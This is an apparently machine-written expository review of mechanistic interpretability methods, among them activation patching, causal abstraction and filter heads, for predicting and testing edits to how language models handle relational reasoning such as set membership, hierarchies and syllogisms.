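# Editing the circuits of language models to change relational reasoning predictably

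## Relational tasks, model circuits and the ways of intervening on them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which parts of the network produce a given behaviour, and by what steps. Anyone who has a model's weights can read and overwrite the numbers inside it while it runs, so they can test an explanation of how a part works by changing that part and checking whether the model's answer changes as expected.

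Relational questions are about how things are related, such as whether a pear is a fruit, which country a city is in, or what follows from two premises. They make the test demanding because their answers depend on one another. If an edit makes a model place Tokyo in France, the model must also place it in Europe instead of Asia to be consistent, but it can easily change the first answer without changing the second.

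Most of the methods need direct access to a model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its answer), as Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from open models, often small ones, and often from tasks where researchers look at a single word of output.

### Four kinds of relational task

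The simplest relational task is judging membership, such as whether a pear is a fruit. The condition that an item must meet, here "is a fruit", is the predicate. Experimenters often pose the question as a search. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B, an open model with 80 layers, a list of objects and asked it to find the fruit.

In a hierarchy, each item belongs to the one above it. Tokyo is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia. Japan is Tokyo's parent, and Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia are all its ancestors. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) write each step as a triple of child, relation and parent. They treat the step from Tokyo to Japan as a different relation from the step from Japan to Eastern Asia, because a model may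 well handle the two differently. Their hierarchies cover places, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics.

In inheritance, an item takes on the properties of its category. For example, a Labrador is a dog and dogs bark, so a Labrador barks. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) is a benchmark of 976 edits based on this pattern, covering 164 subjects, 41 categories and 183 properties. Each edit assigns a subject to a new category without mentioning any of the properties, and the benchmark tests whether the edited model also applies the new category's properties to the subject. If an edit makes a cobra a dog, the cobra should bark and play fetch, but any properties that snakes and dogs share should stay the same.

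The fourth task is deduction from premises in the prompt. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used syllogisms of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which the model should complete with C. The problems in *A Implies B* (2024) also contain irrelevant information. For example, the rules might be that A or B implies C and that D implies E. The prompt gives truth values for A, B and D, and the question is about C. The model has to find the rule relevant to C, then the facts relevant to that rule, and ignore D and E.

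### Relations in the weights and relations in the prompt

A language model learns some relations in training, such as that Tokyo is in Japan, and stores them in its weights. Other relations, such as that all A are B, are stated in the prompt and hold only for that prompt. An intervention on a stored relation can change the fact or the model's internal representation of an item. For a stated relation, the weights contain nothing about the particular A and B, so editing the weights can change only the procedure that the model applies to premises in general.

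Many tasks require both information from the prompt and knowledge the model already has. In the fruit search, the prompt contains the list, but the model must already know that a pear is a fruit. In syllogisms with real words, a model can likewise complete "all men are" with "mortal" without using the premises. Kim and colleagues therefore compared three versions: one with letters instead of words, about which the model has no relevant knowledge; one with true premises; and one with false premises, such as "all people are blond". Only a model that uses the premises will conclude that all pilots are blond.

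The reverse precaution applies to stored relations. Sakata and colleagues first tested each model with multiple-choice questions and kept only the relations it got right, because a failed attempt to change a city's country means little if the model never associated the city with its original country. Powell and colleagues made the same category changes in two ways, by altering the weights and by asking the model in the prompt to imagine that the subject belonged to the new category.

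### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds to. The model then passes through its layers. Each contains a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The output of layer $\ell$ is

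$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + m^{\ell} + \sum_{j} a^{\ell j}$$

where $m^{\ell}$ is the MLP's contribution and $a^{\ell j}$ that of head $j$. The plus signs matter a good deal for what follows. Components add to the stream and do not replace it, so a component in layer 20 can read what a head wrote in layer 3, and a researcher can swap one contribution while all the others stay in the sum.

An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream. The query at the current position represents what the head is looking for, the key at each earlier position represents what that position has to offer, and the value is the content that the head will carry over if the two match. The head compares the query $q_t$ with all the keys $K$ and turns the matches into weights that sum to one:

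$$\text{weights} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in the query vector. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results, and uses another matrix to convert the sum back to the format of the residual stream. In the fruit search, a head at the final token might form a query that matches the key of "pear" but not those of "truck" and "sofa". It would then put most of its weight on "pear" and copy information about it to the final token, where the model has to answer.

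An MLP processes each token position separately and cannot read from the others. Researchers commonly describe attention heads as routing and combining information, and MLPs as storing facts. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) adopts this division, which is only a rough guide.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Researchers mostly work with the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Because the residual stream is a sum, the contributions of different components to this difference roughly add up. Their effects on probabilities do not add up in this way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points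 out that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started.

### What counts as a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on one task. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLPs (or smaller units, for more detail), and an edge connects two nodes wherever the output of one can form part of the other's input. At the level of detail they chose, GPT-2 Small, an early and very small OpenAI model, has about 32,000 edges. Their algorithm kept 68 of them for the task of completing a year range with an end year later than its start year.

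In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) list the three usual criteria for judging whether a circuit accounts for a model's performance on a task. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's output on the task when the rest of the model is disabled. It is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts, a criterion that is needed because the entire model is trivially faithful to itself. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Kim and colleagues' definition similarly requires a circuit to be both sufficient and necessary for the model's performance.

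The crudest way to test whether a component is necessary is to disable it, which is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the average over a dataset, which is slightly better motivated, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If performance collapses, the model needed the component, but the test doesn't show what for. A prompt about the Colosseum is also an English sentence and a statement about a location, and removing a head that handles any of these may spoil the answer. Outputs of zero can also push the rest of the model into states it never normally enters, and some of the damage may come from that, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge for their own experiments.

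### Activation patching, with numbers

Activation patching deals with both problems by replacing an internal value with one the model produced on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect. The procedure runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt, then reruns it on one of them with a value copied from the run on the other.

In this example, the clean prompt is "All K are M. All M are R. Therefore, all K are", and the right answer is R. The corrupted prompt replaces the second M with a new letter: "All K are M. All T are R. Therefore, all K are". This breaks the link between M and R, so M is now the only supported answer. Kim and colleagues corrupt their syllogisms in this way. The prompts have the same length and form, so any difference between the two runs comes from the broken link. The score is the logit of R minus the logit of M. All the numbers below are invented.

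| Run | Logit of R | Logit of M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 14.0 | 11.0 | +3 |
| Corrupted prompt | 10.0 | 11.0 | −1 |
| Corrupted prompt, one head's output from the clean run | 11.5 | 10.5 | +1 |
| Clean prompt, the same head's output from the corrupted run | 13.5 | 11.5 | +2 |

The first two runs fix the scale: the corruption is worth 4 points of logit difference. The third run is denoising. The researcher saves the head's output on the clean prompt, runs the corrupted prompt, and overwrites the head's output with the saved one at the moment the model reaches it. Everything downstream then computes as usual. The sufficiency score is the share of the gap that the patch restores:

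$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}} = \frac{1-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.5$$

The fourth run is noising, the same operation in the opposite direction. Nguyen and colleagues score it with the same formula, now applied to the patched clean run:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75$$

Despite its name, this second score is lower for more necessary components. A value of 1 means that the patch left the model's behaviour unchanged, and a value near 0 means that it destroyed the clean behaviour. The head in the example restores half of the behaviour on its own, but corrupting it removes only a quarter.

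These results are consistent if a second head does much the same work. Either head can then supply the answer, so restoring one helps a lot and corrupting one does little harm. Corrupting both might lower the difference to −0.6, for a necessity score of 0.1. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an OR gate, and denoising is the better tool for finding its parts. In an AND gate, the answer needs two components at once, so denoising only one achieves nothing, but noising reveals them. A researcher who runs only one of the two tests can therefore miss part of a circuit.

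A patch that only damages the model can also raise the score. If the model no longer prefers either letter, the difference moves from −1 to 0, which gives a sufficiency of 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately, which would reveal the problem. Normalisation also fails when the corruption hardly affects the model, because the denominator is close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues discard pairs of prompts with a gap below 0.5.

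The same logic applies to a whole circuit, but the patch covers many components at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures sufficiency by the model's accuracy when every edge outside the circuit carries values from other inputs. It measures necessity by the model's accuracy when only the parts outside the circuit remain intact, which is close to zero if the circuit is necessary.

A patch can also replace only part of a head. Overwriting only the query tests whether the head's attention pattern depends on what changed between the prompts, while overwriting only the value tests whether the information the head moves depends on that change. Researchers call a patch an interchange intervention when the swapped activation is supposed to represent a named variable in a causal model of the task, such as "the predicate".

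### Finding circuits in larger models

Patching every component separately takes one run of the model per component per example. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each head on 500 pairs of prompts takes 512,000 runs. There are far more edges than heads. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm, ACDC, that starts at the output and works backwards. It patches one edge at a time with its corrupted value and permanently deletes the edge if the model's output distribution barely changes. ACDC still requires a great many runs.

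Path patching tests whether one component acts directly on another. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, while a path patch lets the altered value reach only one receiving component and holds the rest at their usual values. This distinguishes the case where head A works through head B from the case where A writes directly to the output and B only adjusts the strength of the effect.

Learned masks search over all components together. Sharma and colleagues turned to them because a patch to one head often had little effect on Llama-70B's answer: other heads with the same function, and backup routes, worked against it. They gave every head a mask value and set its query at the last token to

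$$q \leftarrow \text{mask}\cdot q_{\text{source}} + (1-\text{mask})\cdot q_{\text{destination}}$$

so that a mask of 1 brings in the query from the other prompt and a mask of 0 leaves the head alone. Training then adjusts the masks, with the model's own weights frozen, to make the intended new answer as likely as possible, and a penalty keeps the number of selected heads small. Mondorf and colleagues use the same idea to isolate a circuit: their loss adds a term for how far the circuit's output departs from the full model's to a term for the circuit's size. Since gradient descent cannot step between 0 and 1, they train a smooth curve between the two and sharpen it as training proceeds until the masks are effectively binary.

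Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaces the experiment with an estimate. For each edge, it multiplies the gradient of the score by the change in activation:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corrupt}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L$ is the score, such as the logit difference, and $e$ is the activation that the edge carries. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of edges. The researcher ranks the edges by the absolute size of the estimate and keeps the top ones. The same calculation works for a head. In the syllogism example, if the head's relevant activation falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.8, the estimated effect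 is −1.2. The real patch had an effect of −1, moving the logit difference from +3 to +2.

The estimate is a linear approximation based on the slope at the clean activation, so it is inaccurate where the true effect is nonlinear. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and real patching effects (an R² of 0.27), with the estimates on average about twice too large. Averaged over their three tasks, the method still recovered previously known circuits better than ACDC, because a ranking can be useful even when the sizes are wrong. But *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets, found that approximations of this kind did not yield reasonably faithful circuits, and it had to use full patching instead. A widely used refinement, which *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*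 (2025) relies on, brings the estimate closer to the real patching effect by averaging gradients taken at several points between the corrupted and clean values.

All these methods need a corrupted counterpart for each prompt, and the circuit they find depends partly on which counterpart the researcher picks. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components by the directions their gradients share across paraphrases of the same prompt, so it needs no corrupted counterpart. On twelve tasks in two very small models, its results were comparable to or better than those of edge attribution patching.

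### Changes that last and changes that do not

Patching leaves no trace. Once the run is over, the model is what it was. The same holds for steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. To move Paris from France to Germany, for instance, Sakata and colleagues change the residual stream at the last token of "Paris" in every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\lVert h\rVert\,(v_{\text{Germany}} - v_{\text{France}})$$

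The vectors $v$ stand for "part of Germany" and "part of France", and $\beta$ sets the strength. A patch inserts a value that the model computed on another input, whereas a steering vector is constructed by the researcher, so the model may never produce the resulting sum by itself, especially at high strengths.

Weight edits persist. Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples and may alter any parameter. Low-rank fine-tuning, for which LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the standard method, freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

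$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as $W$. Each adapted layer gets its own pair. The low rank limits the correction to 8 directions in the matrix's output, but it does not limit which prompts the correction affects.

Closed-form edits change a weight matrix without training it. The researcher specifies an input vector (say, the model's internal representation of "Labrador") and the desired output, then solves an equation for the weight change that makes the matrix produce that output from that input. ROME, the best-known editor of this type, makes a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix.

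A steering vector acts only on the prompts and positions where it is applied, whereas an edited matrix affects every computation that passes through it, including on prompts the editor never considered. This makes the effects of an edit much harder to predict. If researchers know which components carry out a relational task, can they predict before intervening which answers will change, what they will change to, and which will stay the same? Does the prediction still hold when the change is permanent and the model's answers must also reflect everything that follows from it?

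## What a prediction about an edit has to state

To control a model's relational reasoning predictably, a researcher has to write down, before making an edit, what the model will answer afterwards. Suppose an edit moves Paris from France to Germany. The researcher has to specify the target behaviour, which here is the model's answer when asked which country Paris is in. The prediction also has to include a direction and a size, for instance that the model will answer Germany in at least 80% of prompts where it used to answer France. The researcher then has to list related answers that should change, such as the official language of the country Paris is in, and answers that should stay the same. Paris should still be on the Seine and in Europe, since Germany is in Europe too, and Lyon should still be in France. Finally, the researcher has to specify which inputs the prediction covers, such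 as English questions that mention the city by name.

Finding that accuracy changed after an edit is a much weaker result than confirming a prediction. Suppose a researcher disables an attention head and the model's accuracy on country questions falls from 90% to 60%. This identifies which behaviour changed and in which direction, but only after the fact. It doesn't show which answers the model now gives, whether its answers about continents changed too, or whether the same would happen with other cities. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions, since a fall of 30 points could mean 40 newly wrong answers and 10 newly right ones in every hundred. Above all, the researcher made no prediction that the outcome could have proved wrong.

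### Comparing interventions at two levels

To predict an edit's effects, a researcher needs a description of how the model reaches its answer, and the description must be simple enough to calculate with. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when such a description is faithful to the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

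The description is a high-level causal model, which is a small set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task about sameness. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches ($Y_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($Y_2$), then checks whether $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are equal.

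An alignment connects the algorithm to the network. It assigns each variable a separate group of neurons and a rule for translating that group's activations into the variable's value. Some neurons may not be assigned to any variable. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for this task, four neurons in the first hidden layer stand for $Y_1$ and the other four for $Y_2$.

The test is whether intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the algorithm:

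$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})\big) = \text{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and "Solve" computes the values of all the variables. The function $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates the intervention on the network into one on the algorithm.

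For example, suppose the base input is triangle–triangle and triangle–square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. The source input is square–triangle and triangle–triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is also False. The researcher runs the network on the base input but overwrites the four neurons for $Y_1$ with their values from the source. In the algorithm, the corresponding change makes $Y_1$ False. $Y_2$ is already False, so the answer becomes True. The network should therefore also answer True, although it answers False to both inputs without the patch. If the patch merely carried over the source's answer, the network would answer False.

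With only two possible answers, a network could still pass on one pair of inputs by luck. Each of the four places holds one of three shapes, which gives 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source to test for each variable. The hand-built network passes on all of them, and it also passes when both variables are changed at once.

### Interchange intervention accuracy in a three-level hierarchy

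A trained network may match an algorithm often without matching it every time. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions on which the two give the same answer. For a single variable $Z$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathcal{N}_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)=\mathcal{A}_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

where $D$ is a set of pairs of base input $b$ and source input $s$. $\mathcal{N}_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer to $b$ when the part aligned with $Z$ takes its value from $s$, and $\mathcal{A}_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The term in brackets counts as 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

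In a hierarchy of city, country and continent, the proposed algorithm looks up the country from the city, then the continent from the country. The researcher thinks a certain part of the residual stream at the city's name holds the country, and swaps that part between cities. After each swap, the researcher asks the model which country and which continent the base city is in. This example uses invented model answers.

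| Base city | Source of the country | Algorithm's answers | Model's answers | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Berlin | Germany, Europe | Germany, Europe | 2 |
| Paris | Tokyo | Japan, Asia | Japan, Europe | 1 |
| Berlin | Paris | France, Europe | France, Europe | 2 |
| Berlin | Tokyo | Japan, Asia | Japan, Europe | 1 |
| Tokyo | Paris | France, Europe | France, Asia | 1 |
| Tokyo | Berlin | Germany, Europe | Germany, Asia | 1 |

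The model matches the algorithm on 8 of 12 answers, for an IIA of 0.67. That looks like a partial success, but the errors are all of one kind. The country is right every time. The continent is right only when both cities are in Europe, so that it should not have changed anyway, and it is wrong in all four cases where it should have changed. This model does not work out the continent from the part that the researcher swapped. It may look it up directly from the city. Anyone who used the algorithm to forecast an edit would be right about the parent and wrong about the ancestor. (Doing nothing at all would score 2 out of 12, which is the baseline to compare 0.67 with.)

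Even a perfect score on these two questions would not show that the edit changed only the country, because swapping the entire city would also change both answers. A third question, about the city's river, can distinguish the two cases. If the edit replaced only Paris's country with Tokyo's, the model should still place Paris on the Seine. Swapping in Lyon's country should change nothing, since Lyon is also in France.

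In a trained network, a variable may be spread over many neurons that also do other work. Researchers therefore often rotate the activation vector into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates and rotate back. They use gradient descent to find the rotation that makes the network's output match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say whether the amount was in the range, which is a question about set membership.

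Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The first checks the amount against the lower bound as a separate step, and the second checks it against each bound separately. Both reached an IIA at or above Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. The third computes the midpoint of the range and measures the distance to it, and the fourth treats the range as a single unit. These two peaked at about 0.72, even though a random rotation already gave them about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the first two. The interventions therefore supported the first two algorithms over the others, although all four fit Alpaca's ordinary behaviour equally well.

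### When the map does the work

The rotation for Alpaca is a matrix of 16.8 million numbers, which training adjusts to make the test succeed. Training might therefore build the algorithm into the rotation instead of finding it in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm for the task if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex.

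The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that any two inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has, for each possible answer, an activation that produces it. It also assumes a countable set of inputs and enough neurons, in the right order, to pair with the algorithm's variables. Roughly, a powerful enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and write back an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network only has to store the input and turn the final activation into an answer, since the map can do all the computation in between.

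Sutter and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can find such maps. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on a task where one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. With a non-linear map, the IIA reached 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A non-linear map also reached over 80% on a numerical version of the two-pairs task in a much smaller network with random weights. A high IIA from an unrestricted map is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

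One reply is to limit the map to linear functions such as rotations, for which the theorem doesn't hold. The experiments give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task. But this reply assumes the model stores the relevant variable linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned some of the task. Researchers could instead report how the score rises with the map's complexity, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

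Testing on unseen inputs looks like the better reply, at least for forecasting edits. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names missing from its training data, the IIA was low. Testing it on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem. For a hierarchy, this suggests fitting the map on cities from some countries and testing it on cities from others. The test requires no assumption about how the model stores information, and a forecast has to cover new cases anyway. However, the test is not a complete safeguard, because a swap can also work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

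### Control conditions

A prediction attributes an effect to a particular component or direction, so the researcher has to check that editing others would not have the same effect. The simplest control is to disable random heads. If disabling five chosen heads ruins the model's answers about fruit, the researcher also disables many random sets of five. If these do similar damage, the effect is not specific to the chosen heads.

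Random heads from the whole model can make the comparison too easy, because the damage from editing a head may depend on its layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. If the five chosen heads are all in layers 14 to 16, fewer than one in ten random heads will come from those layers. A layer-matched control uses the same number of heads from each layer as the circuit does, which leaves the heads' function as the main difference.

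Steering experiments need a control that adds a random vector of the same length at the same layer and token position, because any large enough vector can disrupt a model. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so this control mostly shows the effect of the vector's length. A stricter control adds a meaningful vector with the wrong content. For example, if adding the difference between the vectors for Germany and France makes the model place Paris in Germany, adding the difference between those for Kenya and Brazil should not.

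A control can also test a position where the information can't exist yet. Wu and colleagues trained their map on the token just before the amount in the prompt. Alpaca has not read the amount at that point, so it can't have compared it with anything, and a high score would have shown that the map was at fault.

Held-out categories test how far the explanation extends. Suppose a researcher selects heads using lists of fruit and vehicles and believes the heads apply whatever predicate the prompt contains. The same heads should then work for furniture and musical instruments without further fitting. If they fail, they may be specific to fruit and vehicles, which testing on new lists of fruit would not reveal.

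### Forecasting behaviour under new conditions

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) generalize this standard in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, arguing that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that a correct forecast under new conditions is the strongest evidence of understanding. Their main example is a model that must choose a grammatical gender when translating "the doctor" into Spanish. If every man in the training data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, a neuron that produces the masculine form might respond to doctors or to men, and repeating the experiment on similar data will never show which. The two explanations predict different results only on new sentences, such as one about a female doctor. They also call for different edits, because the neuron shows a bias only if it responds to the profession.

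Lee and colleagues criticise many proposed features for affecting several behaviours at once, for having different effects on similar inputs, and for being only one of several candidates that fit the same evidence. For example, a feature linked to refusing requests came from a model's activations on chat data and did not carry over to ordinary web text. They rate four families of methods and find that none clearly avoids all three problems. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and do not cover circuits or interchange interventions. But the argument applies especially to edits, because an edited model is always a condition that no one has observed before.

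Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a circuit to make a prediction of this kind and tested it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections and makes its role easier to trace. In one task, the model had to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two, so it had to track its position in a small hierarchy.

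The circuit works in three steps. The embedding of an opening bracket marks that token in the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 then spreads its attention almost evenly over all the tokens so far, so it computes an average:

$$\text{depth signal} \propto \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

A head in layer 4 compares this signal with a threshold and favours the double bracket if the signal is high enough.

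Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets, and the formula predicts when it will fail. Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets when the signal is above 0.07 and with one when it is below (these numbers are invented). A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens gives 0.05, and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the flat list raises the signal to about 0.10, so the model should wrongly close the list with two brackets. Lengthening the nested list to 40 tokens lowers its signal to 0.05, so the model should wrongly close it with one.

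Gao and colleagues found both errors. The stray bracket made the model close a flat list twice, and long nested lists made it leave out a bracket. The failures on long lists occurred in both the full model and the isolated circuit, and they varied with the strength of the depth signal. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, although no one had traced their circuits.

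Judged as a prediction about an edit, this forecast does well on the target behaviour, the direction of the change and the inputs, and the formula gives at least a rough guide to the size of the change. But the researchers changed the prompt, not the model, and they did not forecast which other answers would change if someone altered the circuit. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so an edit could affect much besides brackets. Forecasting those side effects would require more evidence, such as how much the circuit overlaps with others.

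Another experiment in the same study comes closer to forecasting the effect of an edit. Gao and colleagues identified a channel in a sparse model that represents whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They translated a change in that channel into a change in the activations of a dense four-layer model. As expected, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change for another task, predicting whether a line of code should end in a colon, moved the probabilities in the expected direction but less sharply.

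All these models are very small. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, the download page for the model with the bracket circuit, lists 0.4 billion parameters, and most of those are zero. Most models in the study have eight layers and can read only 256 tokens at a time. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so training a frontier model this way is impractical. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these models remain unexplained, and that the approach is not guaranteed to extend to more capable systems.

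## How models pick out the members of a set

The most complete account of set membership in a large model concerns filter heads, a group of attention heads that Sharma and colleagues found in Llama-70B. In one of their prompts, the model has to pick the fruit from a list of a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen. Llama-70B gets 99% of such questions right. Because the account identifies where the model holds the condition "is a fruit", it also predicts what the model will answer if someone replaces that condition with another.

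### How a filter head selects an item

The model's early layers add information about each item in the list to the residual stream at that item. By the middle layers, the vector at "peach" encodes that a peach is a fruit. Filter heads compute their keys from these vectors, so the key for "peach" reflects its category. A filter head's query at the final token, the colon after "Answer", encodes the predicate, so it matches the keys of the fruits.

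Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scaled match between query and key is 5 for the peach and 1 for each of the other four items. If we ignore the rest of the prompt, the peach gets $e^5/(e^5+4e) \approx 0.93$ of the head's attention.

Sharma and colleagues tested the account by copying queries from one prompt to another. In one example, the task in the source prompt is to find the fruit among a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance. The task in the destination prompt is to find the vehicle among a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, and the model correctly chooses the scooter. The researchers saved the filter heads' queries at the end of the source prompt and wrote them over those heads' queries at the end of the destination prompt. If the queries hold the predicate, the model should now choose the peach.

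Sharma and colleagues patched 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, which they had located with learned masks. The model then gave the predicted item the highest probability of any on the list in 86% of 512 examples. They report this interchange intervention accuracy as a causality score of 0.863, compared with zero for the same patch on 79 random heads.

The queries might have carried the source prompt's answer instead of its predicate. A cherry is more like a peach than a scooter, so a query for "cherry" could also select the peach. To check this, the researchers used source prompts that asked for a fruit when the list contained none. The score was still 0.80, so most of the effect does not depend on a stored answer.

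Another experiment tested the keys. The researchers moved the fruit query into the destination prompt and also swapped the keys of the peach and an unrelated item, such as the watch. The watch's key now matched "is a fruit", but the head would still copy information about a watch from that position. The model should therefore answer with the watch, which is neither a fruit nor a vehicle. The model gave the predicted item in 432 of 552 such cases, a score of 0.783.

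The account also predicts what happens when a researcher adds two queries together, because the match between a query and a key is a dot product:

$$(q_{\text{fruit}} + q_{\text{vehicle}})\cdot k = q_{\text{fruit}}\cdot k + q_{\text{vehicle}}\cdot k$$

With the invented numbers above, a fruit or a vehicle scores 5 + 1 = 6 and anything else scores 2, so the sum should act as "is a fruit or a vehicle". In lists with exactly one item that met either condition, the combined query selected it in 334 of 512 cases (0.65). This is clearly worse than with a single predicate, but the model had never computed the combined query itself.

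### How far the predicate carries

The researchers trained the masks on object categories, so some of the 0.863 may come from fitting the heads to the task. Held-out conditions provide stronger evidence. The table shows scores for four models. The researchers chose the heads separately for each model, but always on object categories. The reminder is a line before the list, such as an instruction to recall the nationality of the people in it.

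| Condition | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B | Gemma-9B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.756 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 | – | – |
| Nationality, with reminder | 0.625 | 0.404 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Landmark's country | 0.576 | 0.410 | – | – |
| Landmark's country, with reminder | 0.670 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
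| Rhyme | 0.041 | 0.018 | – | – |

Professions are the clearest success. Heads chosen for finding fruit and furniture also find the actor in a list of celebrities almost as reliably. Nationality is much harder to redirect, although Llama-70B answers 99% of the unpatched nationality questions correctly. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model had not yet added nationality to its representation of each person, which would leave the query with nothing to match. Consistent with this, reminding the model to recall nationality raised Llama-70B's score by 12 points.

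The patch fails almost completely for rhyme. The researchers scored only questions that the model answered correctly without a patch, so the model must find rhyming words by some other means. The heads' attention also failed to pick out the right items on questions about counting letters or alphabetical order. Filter heads seem to handle the meaning of words rather than their sound or spelling.

Changes in wording matter less. In Gemma-27B, queries moved between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai scored between 0.76 and 0.85 for every pair of languages, and bulleted lists worked about as well as single-line lists. In Llama-70B, the score stayed close to 0.8 with seven wrong items in the list.

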